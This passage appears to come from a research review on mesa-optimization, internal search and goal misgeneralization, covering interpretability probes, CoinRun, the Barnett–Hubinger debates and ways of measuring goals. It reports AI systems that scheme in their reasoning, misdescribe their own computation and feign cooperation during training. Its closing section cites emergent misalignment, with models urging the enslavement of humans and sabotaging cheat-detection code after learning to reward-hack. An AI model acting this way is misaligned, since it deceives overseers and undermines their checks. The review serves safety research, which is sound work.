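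In couplets, the same models met only the first condition. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme worked up to about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning for rhymes in even the smallest models it tested, though the signs were weaker.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that a probe can mislead by detecting information that a model barely uses. They trained probes on three families of open models and found that, in the largest model of each family, activations at the line break predicted the coming rhyme. When they patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models instead depended on the last word of the first line throughout.

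Model size doesn't explain this result, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. All the models in these rhyme experiments are much less capable than today's strongest models, which may plan further ahead.

### A grid-world agent from outside and inside

In the rhyme experiments, the prompt specified the goal, so the researchers could concentrate on how the model reached it. Arghal and colleagues also asked whether GPT-OSS-20B was pursuing the goal in its prompt. At each step, the model received a whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and chose a move. The run ended when the model reached the goal or had used 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route needed.

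The researchers used A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, to work out which moves were optimal on 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities. On grids of 7 by 7 squares, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on grids of 15 by 15. With no inner walls every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. We would expect this from a system that pursues the goal with limited skill. Reflecting or rotating the grids also made no difference to the model, which is evidence against a simple habit such as heading for one corner.

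The model's attraction to useless keys was harder to explain. It always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. In grids without a door, where the key was useless, three quarters of its mistakes took it closer to the key, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

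To test what the model represented about its surroundings, the researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after its written reasoning. Given a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The predictions for all the squares formed a map. On grids of 11 by 11, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a probe with an extra layer of 1,024 units classified 75.7% correctly. The maps nearly always marked the goal, but often marked neighbouring squares as well. On the largest grids, the probe's best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was still less than two squares off on average.

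A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes, since a move that is wrong in the real grid may be right on the map. When the researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were optimal there. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four moves to choose from. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves overall, with about 87% optimal there and 82.5% optimal on the decoded maps. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but each extra position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

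They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once, so that the decoder couldn't use its first guesses to help with later ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using those from afterwards. But the activations from before the reasoning were better for longer sequences. From those, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The maps also became less accurate after the reasoning, falling from 75% to 60%. The reasoning seems to replace broad information about the grid with information about the next move.

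These results don't establish that the model had a plan. A decoder with only the goal's rough location could also predict several moves much better than random guessing, because many routes keep going in the same direction. The interventions were also inconclusive. Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers applied it to every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Patching single layers at the points where they had trained their probes had no effect.

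The evidence from GPT-OSS-20B supports fewer parts of the search definition than the evidence from the Sokoban network. The probes recovered the goal's location and some upcoming moves, but not a set of options or an objective for comparing them. They also had no category for keys, so they couldn't show why the key influenced the model's moves. The experiment that revealed this unintended influence measured only the model's behaviour.

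### Recognizing a goal-directed network

It might be possible to recognize that a network is goal-directed without finding its plans. Xu and Rivera tried to do this by comparing ways of producing a policy. Suppose that we either pick a policy at random, or pick a reward function at random and work out the best policy for it. A classifier then estimates the probability P that a given policy came from the second method. Its goal-directedness is

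P / (1 − P)

A policy with P = 0.9 scores 9, and one that could equally well have come from either method scores 1.

Xu and Rivera tested this in thousands of small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. In each state, at least one action left the agent where it was. The most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed put, since policies that pursue a reward tend to keep moving until they reach it. They also compared policies for ordinary reward functions with policies for sparse ones, whose rare rewards require an agent to look further ahead.

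They applied this idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token of solutions to maths problems, and others on one random token per solution. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations. The classifier also distinguished the two kinds of training in copies trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens per solution between the two groups.

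The classifier detected a trace of how the models were trained, and that trace carried over to new data. It is much less clear whether the trace has anything to do with goals. A model that learns from one token in each solution doesn't necessarily look further ahead than one that learns from every token. Even if the classifier did detect goal-directedness, its score wouldn't show which goal a network has, and the classifier doesn't test for options or an evaluation of them inside the network.

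### Search in written reasoning

If GPT-OSS-20B compared routes, it may have done so in the reasoning it wrote between the two points where Arghal and colleagues probed it. In that case, the model and its written reasoning would together meet the full search definition, as with the model that plans a journey in writing, provided that the reasoning actually determines the move.

An evaluator can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its choice by editing the text. Suppose the model writes that going left takes eight moves and going down takes six, and then goes down. The evaluator could change "six" to "ten" and see whether the model now goes left. This is much easier than finding the right activations to patch. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have also caught models scheming, or working towards secret goals, by reading their reasoning.

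But models don't write everything down. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes without mentioning the plan, and it described its own arithmetic incorrectly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it to add 36 and 59, it answered 95. Asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Its features showed a different method. One group estimated the total at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95.

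According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways, the second by imitating explanations in its training data. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, because the answer can depend on it. But the model may leave out anything it can work out in a single pass, and training that rewards or penalizes the content of its reasoning could make the text less faithful. An evaluator learns something important by finding a search in the text, but finding none doesn't rule out a search in the activations.

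### How much of a network researchers can explain

Researchers are far from fully understanding how a large network works. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They analysed an imperfect copy of the model that reuses the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. The method can therefore miss the crucial step when a model reaches an answer by changing its attention patterns.

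Even the Sokoban network, which is tiny by comparison, isn't fully explained. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of them.

These gaps make it much harder to show that a network doesn't search than to show that it does. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B's attention heads one at a time, none had a measurable effect on the rhyme. Patching the three heads that attended most to the rhyming word had almost no effect. But when they patched the top five together, the model switched rhymes in 46% of attempts. A researcher who had stopped after testing individual heads would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered. The failure of single-layer patches in GPT-OSS-20B may be misleading for the same reason.

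Some researchers have responded by choosing more modest aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the leader of an interpretability team described how the team now starts from safety problems in current models and uses tasks on which it can test whether its methods help.

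## The argument over search and dangerous generalization

It is hard to find search inside a network, and harder still to show that there isn't any. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how closely search is connected with danger. The case for a close connection comes mainly from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) and from Hubinger's later defence of it. We can set it out as four claims:

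1. A system that goes wrong in new conditions can do serious harm only if it stays competent in them.
2. Competence that survives new conditions comes from internal search.
3. A system that searches has an objective, which it represents.
4. That objective can differ from the one that training rewarded.

If all four are true, every network that could do serious harm in this way contains an objective that an evaluator might read and check in advance. If robust competence doesn't require search, an evaluator who looks only for search will approve some dangerous networks. And if a network can search without having a stable objective, the evaluator may find the search but no stable objective to check.

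### Why competence matters

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey distinguish agents that use their abilities to pursue the wrong objective from agents that fail to do anything useful, because the two pose different risks. A trading program that breaks down in an unusual market may trade at random until somebody switches it off, but one that still trades skilfully towards the wrong goal could do damage for much longer before anyone notices.

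The claim is too strong, because an incompetent system can kill people if it controls something dangerous, such as a chemical plant. But the damage it can do depends on what people have connected it to, whereas a competent system may be able to gain control of more on its own. The argument needs only the weaker claim that competence makes much worse outcomes possible.

*Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that gradient descent can make a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A failure that uses the network's intelligence must therefore run on machinery that was already active in training and now behaves badly under different conditions. So the machinery should be there to examine before release. This argument applies whether or not the machinery searches.

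### A lander that follows red ground

Wei Dai, a participant in the discussion of Barnett's first essay, asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett responded in January 2020 with an example based on a standard training environment in which an agent lands a spacecraft on the moon. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags. In Barnett's version, every pad in training is also red, and the agent learns to go by the colour. It follows three fixed rules:

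| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

Suppose the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red. The lander steers to the crater and lands there under full control, without ever comparing two landing sites. Barnett admitted that a safe landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a lunar vehicle that drives into the crater when it should have stopped to wait for instructions.

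Barnett first described the lander as mistaken about what counts as a pad, then pointed out that it had located the red ground correctly. We could equally say its goal differs from ours. More information about the terrain wouldn't correct the error, since the lander doesn't use the flags. A commenter thought that if both descriptions work equally well, we may be projecting a goal onto the lander as much as we would be projecting a mistake.

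The example shows that a few rules can produce goal misgeneralization, but not that they can produce enough competence to be dangerous. The lander copes with a change in the position of the red ground, but it might fly straight into a ridge in its way. Hubinger accepted that simple examples like this exist. He still thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization, though he said he was pretty uncertain.

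### An agent made of cases

Barnett's second example was meant to show that the same design could become very capable. The agent runs in a loop, identifying which of many situations it is in and then carrying out the procedure assigned to that situation. Barnett called it a switch-case agent because programmers call this structure a switch statement. Its procedures can be as powerful as we like. One might prove theorems and another compute the fastest route to Paris.

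Some of these procedures search, but the failure need not come from them. Suppose the agent mistakes a fire drill for a real fire and calls its route planner to get everybody to hospital. The planner correctly finds the fastest route. An evaluator who inspected the planner's objective would find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the loop that called the planner.

Hubinger replied that this is just optimization with a piecewise objective, one that differs by situation. There's no reason to expect objectives to be smooth, and an evaluator could read a fixed switch statement fairly easily. Most of the difficulty would still lie in the optimization. Hubinger was more worried about agents whose objectives change in response to their own optimization, as people's seem to. If each search helps determine the objective of the next, the agent's objective could be very hard to disentangle.

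Barnett answered with the example of a person who has to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Saying that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in worlds where it lands tails only restates the instruction. We could likewise describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever outputs its source code produces.

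Hubinger's reply works best if the agent has few cases and most of them end in a search. An evaluator can then list the cases and check the objective in each. With thousands of nested cases, the piecewise objective might be as long as the agent's program, and describing the agent by its goal would no longer make it easier to predict. Yudkowsky applied the same test to coin tosses, and we can use it to settle the dispute for a particular network by asking how much shorter the description in terms of goals is than the program.

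Another complication is that procedures that don't search individually may search collectively. A commenter gave the example of ants, which find things as a colony by following simple rules. The rules occasionally trap ants in a death spiral, in which they follow one another in a circle, and this is hard to foresee from the rules for a single ant.

### Whether rules can compete with search

Barnett's switch-case agent gets much of its capability from procedures that search. A different objection to agents that don't search at all is that they would lose to agents that plan. One commenter accepted that a large enough lookup table could do anything, but doubted that a practical system could compete without searching at least as much as people do. The commenter asked why evolution gave us the ability to plan if bundles of rules had worked equally well for our ancestors. The commenter withdrew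 this criticism of Barnett, whose agent is allowed to search, but it still counts against agents that don't.

A made-up game shows that some tasks require search. On each turn, the player adds A or B to a string, and SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the result with a code that has no known pattern. After ten turns, the player wins if the first binary digit of the code is 1. No rule of thumb indicates whether A or B is better, so a player who doesn't look ahead wins about half the time. A player who can run the function in advance and tries up to ten sequences of moves fails to find a winning one in only about 1 in 1,000 games.

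The person defending rules replied that the claim was about realistic tasks, but admitted not knowing how to define them. Another participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. At first the child tried moves and took them back. With practice she began to recognize solutions at once, but when the puzzles changed and her intuitions stopped working, she went back to trial and error. This example seems better evidence for the search claim than the scrambling game, because it concerns what happens when conditions change. Learned rules take less effort than search where they apply, but a solver can fall back on search when they stop working.

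Shah objected that search is inefficient and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then finding good plans to compare would be most of the task. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Vendrov made a related criticism of the argument that search is a compact way to store a policy. Besides storage, search needs computation and memory to run, and when these are fixed, the network could have used them for a better policy.

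Choosing among plans can still improve the result. Suppose the quality of a network's proposals follows a bell curve and the network can judge them perfectly. On average, the best of 100 proposals will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of a million will be only about 4.9 better, and finding it takes 10,000 times as much work. So a modest amount of search could be worthwhile in a network that already generates good proposals. This is roughly the kind of search Shah thought possible.

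Evidence from game-playing systems is inconclusive. A commenter noted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, do well in complex settings without a search procedure written by programmers, but they may have learned one. More recently, developers have trained language models such as OpenAI's o-series to reason at length before answering, which another commenter found ironic given Shah's argument about efficiency. Long reasoning shows that extra computation can be worthwhile for a model and its text together. It is weaker evidence about what happens in a single pass through the network, which is the subject of Vendrov's argument.

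In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues deliberately based their case for expecting search on theory rather than concrete examples. The network that plans routes in Sokoban is now one such example, but it can't show that every robustly competent system uses search. Vendrov limited his conclusion to internal search. He allowed that gradient descent might select for other kinds of optimization, such as control, so his argument doesn't show that trained networks will be safe.

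### Whether there is an objective to find

Under the search definition, every system that searches has an objective, but the reflex agent in the chests-and-keys maze suggests that a competent system need not have one. The agent misgeneralizes just as an agent whose objective was to collect keys would, yet the only selection Barnett saw in it was the network's choice of the action with the highest output.

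Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, also doubted that key-collecting would demonstrate mesa-optimization if the agent's policy were that simple. He still wanted someone to build the agent so that people would have something concrete to disagree about.

Mikulik was less sure about agents trained with DQN, a method in which the agent learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If training goes well, these predictions represent the agent's objective quite literally. Policy optimization, another common approach, adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn more reward without requiring the agent to represent reward. Mikulik suggested comparing how consistent the two kinds of agent are in their preferences. A clear difference would be evidence that representing an objective affects how agents behave, not only how they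 are classified.

Barnett's other counterexample in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* was people. He argued that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives for each action, so most of the work goes into producing them, and that there's little reason to think it compares even those by an explicit objective. People are dangerous anyway, so a system needn't be a mesa-optimizer to be dangerous.

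Dai objected that the September 11 attackers must have searched through plans for ones that served an objective. Barnett agreed that an organization that lists its options and their costs would be doing this kind of search, but was thinking of ordinary activities such as walking around, finding food and doing a job. Dai also asked why an objective encoded in the connections between neurons shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that "explicit" means easy to extract, and extracting a consistent reward function from a human brain would be very hard.

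Barnett's answer makes explicitness depend partly on our tools, since an objective that is hard to extract today may be easy to extract later. But an objective that nobody can extract yet is little more useful than no objective to an evaluator who must decide now whether to release a system.

### Three prisoners

A commenter responded to Barnett by imagining an architect designing a prison for three people. Alice thinks about escape in every free moment, and eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as it helps her get out. Carol spends her days reading, working and socializing, but would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends the remaining hour on escape, half of it gathering information about the guards and the grounds and half thinking hard about how to use it.

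Bob's personality is much more like Carol's, but for the prison's architect he is much more like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, which has a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. That calculation doesn't work for Alice or Bob, because either of them will arrange for all five to fail at once. If a good plan takes 500 hours of work, Alice will have one in about a month at 16 hours a day, and Bob will have one in about 16 months.

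The commenter concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimization for a bad goal explains more than a negligible part of a system's behaviour, not whether it explains all of it. This is a good answer to the point about walking around and finding food, since it lets us ignore most of what people do.

The example also supports the claim that search matters. Carol would like to leave too, so the difference in risk between her and Bob comes from planning. But the story assumes that only planning could defeat five layers of security, which Barnett disputed.

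Shah drew a different lesson from Bob. Researchers who assume that dangerous systems are pure mesa-optimizers may try to find the objective in a network's weights and check it. Shah doubted that this would work on a system like Bob, who is risky even though most of what he does serves other ends. A method that looked for one overall objective might return one about books and friends.

### Goals without a theory of goals

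In the same discussion, Mikulik separated two ideas that the 2019 paper had tied together. He was happy to drop the first, that advanced agents are well described as optimizers. The second, which he labelled "Mesa≠Base", is that an agent's own goals will generally differ from the reward used to train it, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. If the goals can differ from the reward in any way, an agent that pursues them competently may produce results that are arbitrarily bad by the reward's standard. Humans are consistent with this, because our goals clearly differ from the reproductive success that evolution selected for.

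Shah held much the same view and described three kinds of case. In the most general, the system generalizes in some bad way. In the middle case, it makes sense to call the system goal-directed, but its goal differs from the one it was trained on. In the most specific, the system contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function. Shah worried about the middle case and thought that the 2019 paper left most readers worrying about the most specific one. If people were going to worry about the wrong case, he preferred that it be the most general. Mikulik agreed about the middle case and admitted using "mesa-optimiser" for it, even though the paper's definition doesn't cover it.

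Shah doubts that the systems will search. This is consistent with his argument that deep learning would produce mesa-optimizers if it reached human level, because that argument used Flint's definition, which is based on results.

Barnett proposed going further and speaking only of malign generalization until researchers understand these systems better. A wrong theory of what is inside a network can lead people to look for things that aren't there. Mikulik thought this too limiting, because he expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents are built. He thought researchers could talk about goals without assuming too much, as they do when they talk about optimization.

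In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski similarly argued that a system that searches and one that doesn't are equally concerning if they are equally effective. Demski thought a network without search could learn effective ways to pursue an end it wasn't trained for because a realistic network compresses what it learns into simple strategies. Such strategies, like the lander's preference for red ground, can work well on the training examples and still serve the wrong end elsewhere.

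Demski also gave the best reason for thinking that a represented objective makes a difference. If a system has only learned a bad habit, we have little reason to expect its other bad habits to serve the same end. Suppose the keys are behind a gate that opens with a lever. The key-counting planner will pull the lever if its map shows what the lever does. The reflex agent has no reason to, because its habit involves only keys it can see. To pursue a wrong end systematically, a system seems to need something that directs its separate behaviours toward that end, and a represented objective would do that without search.

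None of these writers disputes that a system's goal can differ from the one it was trained on, but they disagree about what form the system's goal takes and therefore where to look for it.

### What each definition recommends

On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguished inner alignment from outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that matches what people want. If dangerous models search, the natural approach to inner alignment is to find the model's objective and check it. Wentworth proposed replacing the target of the search with one that we choose, which would leave only the outer alignment problem.

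Shah's main objection was that this relies on the model having a search we can retarget, and he thought the systems that matter probably don't have one. He also pointed out that efficient search methods use estimates suited to a particular goal. A*, for example, extends whichever route has the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. If we changed the destination but not the estimates, it would search in the wrong places. Wentworth replied that there are general methods for producing such estimates. In a maze, for example, we can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a usable estimate for any destination.

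They also disagreed about search in people. Wentworth thought that we could retarget an adult's search if we could read and edit the brain, since we already give people new targets all the time. His example was a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. Shah asked which part we would replace, because something in the person decides what to search for next. Wentworth answered that we would set the target of the outermost search and let it choose its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network might be structured this way, but still expected search to play a minor role.

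Shah preferred methods that, unlike retargeting, remain useful when we understand a network only partly. In debate, for example, AI systems criticize each other in front of a judge. A debater that can identify only a few of its opponent's active neurons might still show that the opponent is thinking about how to make a pathogen.

Shah also divided the alignment problem differently, into getting strong performance in normal situations and acceptable behaviour in all situations. This division doesn't mention objectives, so it covers the lander as well as the planner. Developers could paint the lander's training pads in different colours, and test whether the switch-case agent recognizes situations correctly. These remedies don't depend on how the system works, but somebody has to think of the relevant change in conditions.

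A tool that removed every mesa-optimizer would do nothing about the lander or the guided missile in *Selection vs Control*, which may steer by a formula towards an objective that it represents. Yet under the search definition, the tool would appear to solve inner alignment completely.

Mikulik defended looking inside a system by arguing that any description of it as an agent with an objective is an approximation that fails in some situations. If we know only that a system looks as if it optimizes for something, we can't tell when it will stop doing so. If we also know that it makes decisions by evaluating that thing, we can expect trouble where its model of the world is wrong or where the evaluation isn't properly connected to the rest of the system.

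Inspection may also be necessary if a system understands that it is in training. Demski points out that a system which keeps its goal separate from its knowledge of the world can improve its training score by learning more about the world, without its goal moving closer to the intended one. It may learn that cooperating for now serves its own goal. Painting the pads in more colours would fix the lander, but such a system might land on every pad during training and go to the crater afterwards.

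## How the measures fare on observed misgeneralization

A simple example shows what each measure can reveal before conditions change. Two agents each start in the middle of a corridor and make a single choice to go left or right. In training, a coin is always at the right-hand end, and an agent gets a reward for reaching it. One agent has learned to go to the coin, and the other has learned to go right.

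If the baseline is a random move, reaching the coin has a probability of 1/2, so both agents score 1 bit of optimization power. Both also score 0.69 nats of MEG for the coin, the most that a single choice between two moves allows. If the coin is instead equally likely to be at either end, the agent that goes right scores 1 bit when it finds the coin and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.5 bits, the same as moving at random. Its MEG for the coin drops to zero, because knowing where the coin is no longer helps predict its moves.

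We can calculate the same scores for reaching the right-hand end:

| Score | Coin agent, training | Right agent, training | Coin agent, afterwards | Right agent, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power, coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Optimization power, right-hand end | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| MEG, coin | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| MEG, right-hand end | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 | 0.69 nats |

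In training, the scores are all equal because the two agents behave identically, and a better formula wouldn't help. After the change, the scores identify both goals. An evaluator who thinks of putting the coin on the left can tell the agents apart in one trial.

A test for search can instead help forecast how an agent will handle a new obstacle. Suppose some agents plan their routes and others follow reflexes, and we put a wall across the right-hand side of the corridor with a ladder beside it. A planner heading right climbs over the wall, while a reflex agent that only steps right gets stuck. An evaluator could have used a search test to forecast this during training, when both agents behaved alike. But planners can head for the coin or for the right-hand end, so the evaluator would also have to identify the planner's objective to forecast where it will go. The forecast for the reflex agent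 is uncertain too, because if there were walls in training, the agent may have learned to climb whenever something blocks its way.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend the rest of their time in different places. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely correlate with them. They also think that reverse-engineering a network might reveal goals that persist after a distribution shift, though they consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

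### The coin in a real game

The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version where the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

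In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. This is weak evidence that it had partly learned the intended goal, because a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, as the coin was often in its path. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

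If we use the simple program as the baseline, getting the coin scores 0.85 bits. The trained agent averages 0.50 bits and the program averages 0.47, so optimization power correctly indicates that the agent was hardly optimizing for coins.

Suppose the baseline were a less capable agent that pressed buttons at random and got the coin in 5% of levels. Getting the coin would then score 4.3 bits, and the trained agent would average 2.6 bits, compared with 0.2 for the baseline. An evaluator could easily conclude that the trained agent was pursuing the coin. A baseline reveals the wrong goal only if it is already good at moving right, and an evaluator would probably choose such a baseline only after suspecting that goal.

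### What inspection would have predicted

Langosco and colleagues' agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the two learn together. The critic would be a natural place to look for the agent's objective.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An evaluator who ran this test before release would have had good reason to doubt that the agent valued coins. But they might also have wrongly concluded that the goal was to reach the wall, because the estimates peaked just before it. When the researchers replaced the wall with one that the agent could pass through, the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far.

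Langosco and colleagues didn't test whether the actor searches, so we don't know whether the agent that made goal misgeneralization famous would have passed a test for search. They point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization.

One behavioural measure, Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, has been applied to paths through a small grid. It classified a policy that had learned to reach a fixed goal from a fixed start as an agent with probability 0.9999. Such a policy might behave in three ways when conditions change. If it went reliably to the goal's old position or to its new one, the probability stayed at 0.9999. If it had only memorized a route and got stuck when the start moved, the probability fell to 0.07. The measure can therefore distinguish competent behaviour from a breakdown after the change, but it can't predict which of the three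 behaviours will occur, because all three policies could have produced the same path in training.

In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. Its training was equally consistent with a preference for the colour or for the shape. An evaluator who knew which feature the network responded to could have predicted the choice, whether or not the network searched.

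### How few levels can reveal the goal

The training record can also help forecast misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization in CoinRun became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. When Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, their agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. But in a maze where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent still relied on position until they varied where the cheese appeared across a fairly large region.

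*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training can settle on a proxy goal if too few levels distinguish it from the true goal. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. If only 1% of the training levels distinguish the two goals, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If 90% of the levels distinguish them and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each of those, it loses more than 0.45 on average, which is too much for training to stop there.

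The paper proposes judging a policy by its regret, which is how far its score on a level falls short of the best possible score there. The evaluator looks for the levels where regret is highest. A policy that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is away from the policy's path. If the highest regret is small, the policy will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the levels considered.

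Regret is an outcome measure that can be used without a list of suspected goals. It requires a simulator that can produce levels that reveal misgeneralization, a way to find those levels, and a reward that is correct in them. In the paper's experiments, regret-based training methods were less prone to goal misgeneralization than standard training, but they didn't always prevent it.

Armstrong and colleagues had an agent explore 50 of the changed levels without reward, and their proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued both goals equally, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The person's choice between the coin and the end supplied the one bit of information that training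 in the corridor had left out.

The agent could also ask for help during use. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores this in the same game, weighing how often the agent gets the coin against how often it asks a supervisor for help.

### What past behaviour can rule out

An evaluator can't always test an AI system in new situations before release. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much records of its past behaviour let us predict. Their assumptions are favourable: the AI knows exactly what its decisions lead to in the training environment, it chooses whatever is best according to some causal model of the world, and the observer knows its utility function. The analysis applies whether or not the AI literally stores such a model or searches for its decisions.

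In the example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease, and we want to know which it will prefer for patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. Two fifths of the training patients had good blood pressure without the drug. Among them, A worked for half and B for everyone. We don't know how well either treatment would have worked for the other three fifths if their blood pressure had been good.

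If everybody had good blood pressure, A could work for 20% to 80% of patients, and B for 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which treatment the AI would choose. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the records equally well. In one, A works for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%.

We could have ruled out A if the new condition had been common in training. If 90% of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A's range would have been 45% to 55% and B's 90% to 100%. In the corridor, the coin was never on the left during training, so by the same reasoning, both moves remain possible.

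Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the AI knows that something has changed but not how. Uncertainty about the AI's goal also widens the ranges. Suppose the AI pursues a stand-in for health that is favourable at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy. Its maximum possible preference for A over B then rises from 0.4 to 0.64, on a scale that goes up to 1. If we know nothing about how the stand-in relates to health, the figure is 1, so the records don't limit it at all.

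These limits allow for every causal model that fits the records, however unlikely, so predictions may be better in practice. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, some of an agent's choices predicted the rest well. Bellot and colleagues also show that the ranges narrow if we observe the AI in more environments or know something about the causes involved. Inspecting a network could therefore improve predictions even if it revealed no search, by showing which causal relationships the network represents.

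### Narrow training with broad effects

The goals that an agent might have learned in a corridor are fairly easy to list, but researchers have found changes in language models' behaviour that few people would have thought to test for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When they asked the model unrelated questions, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

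As with the coin, a model could learn more than one lesson from the examples, such as to write insecure code or to harm the people it was supposed to help. In another version of the examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these learned to write the same kind of code but didn't become broadly misaligned. A measure based only on how often the code was insecure would have missed the difference between the two models.

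Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for a cause inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared a model's activity before and after this kind of fine-tuning and found several patterns that had become stronger, including one associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening this pattern made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model made them less common.

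An evaluator could monitor a pattern like this, but it isn't search. The researchers didn't identify a set of options or an objective for scoring them. An inspection that looked only for search could have missed this cause.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other tests. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

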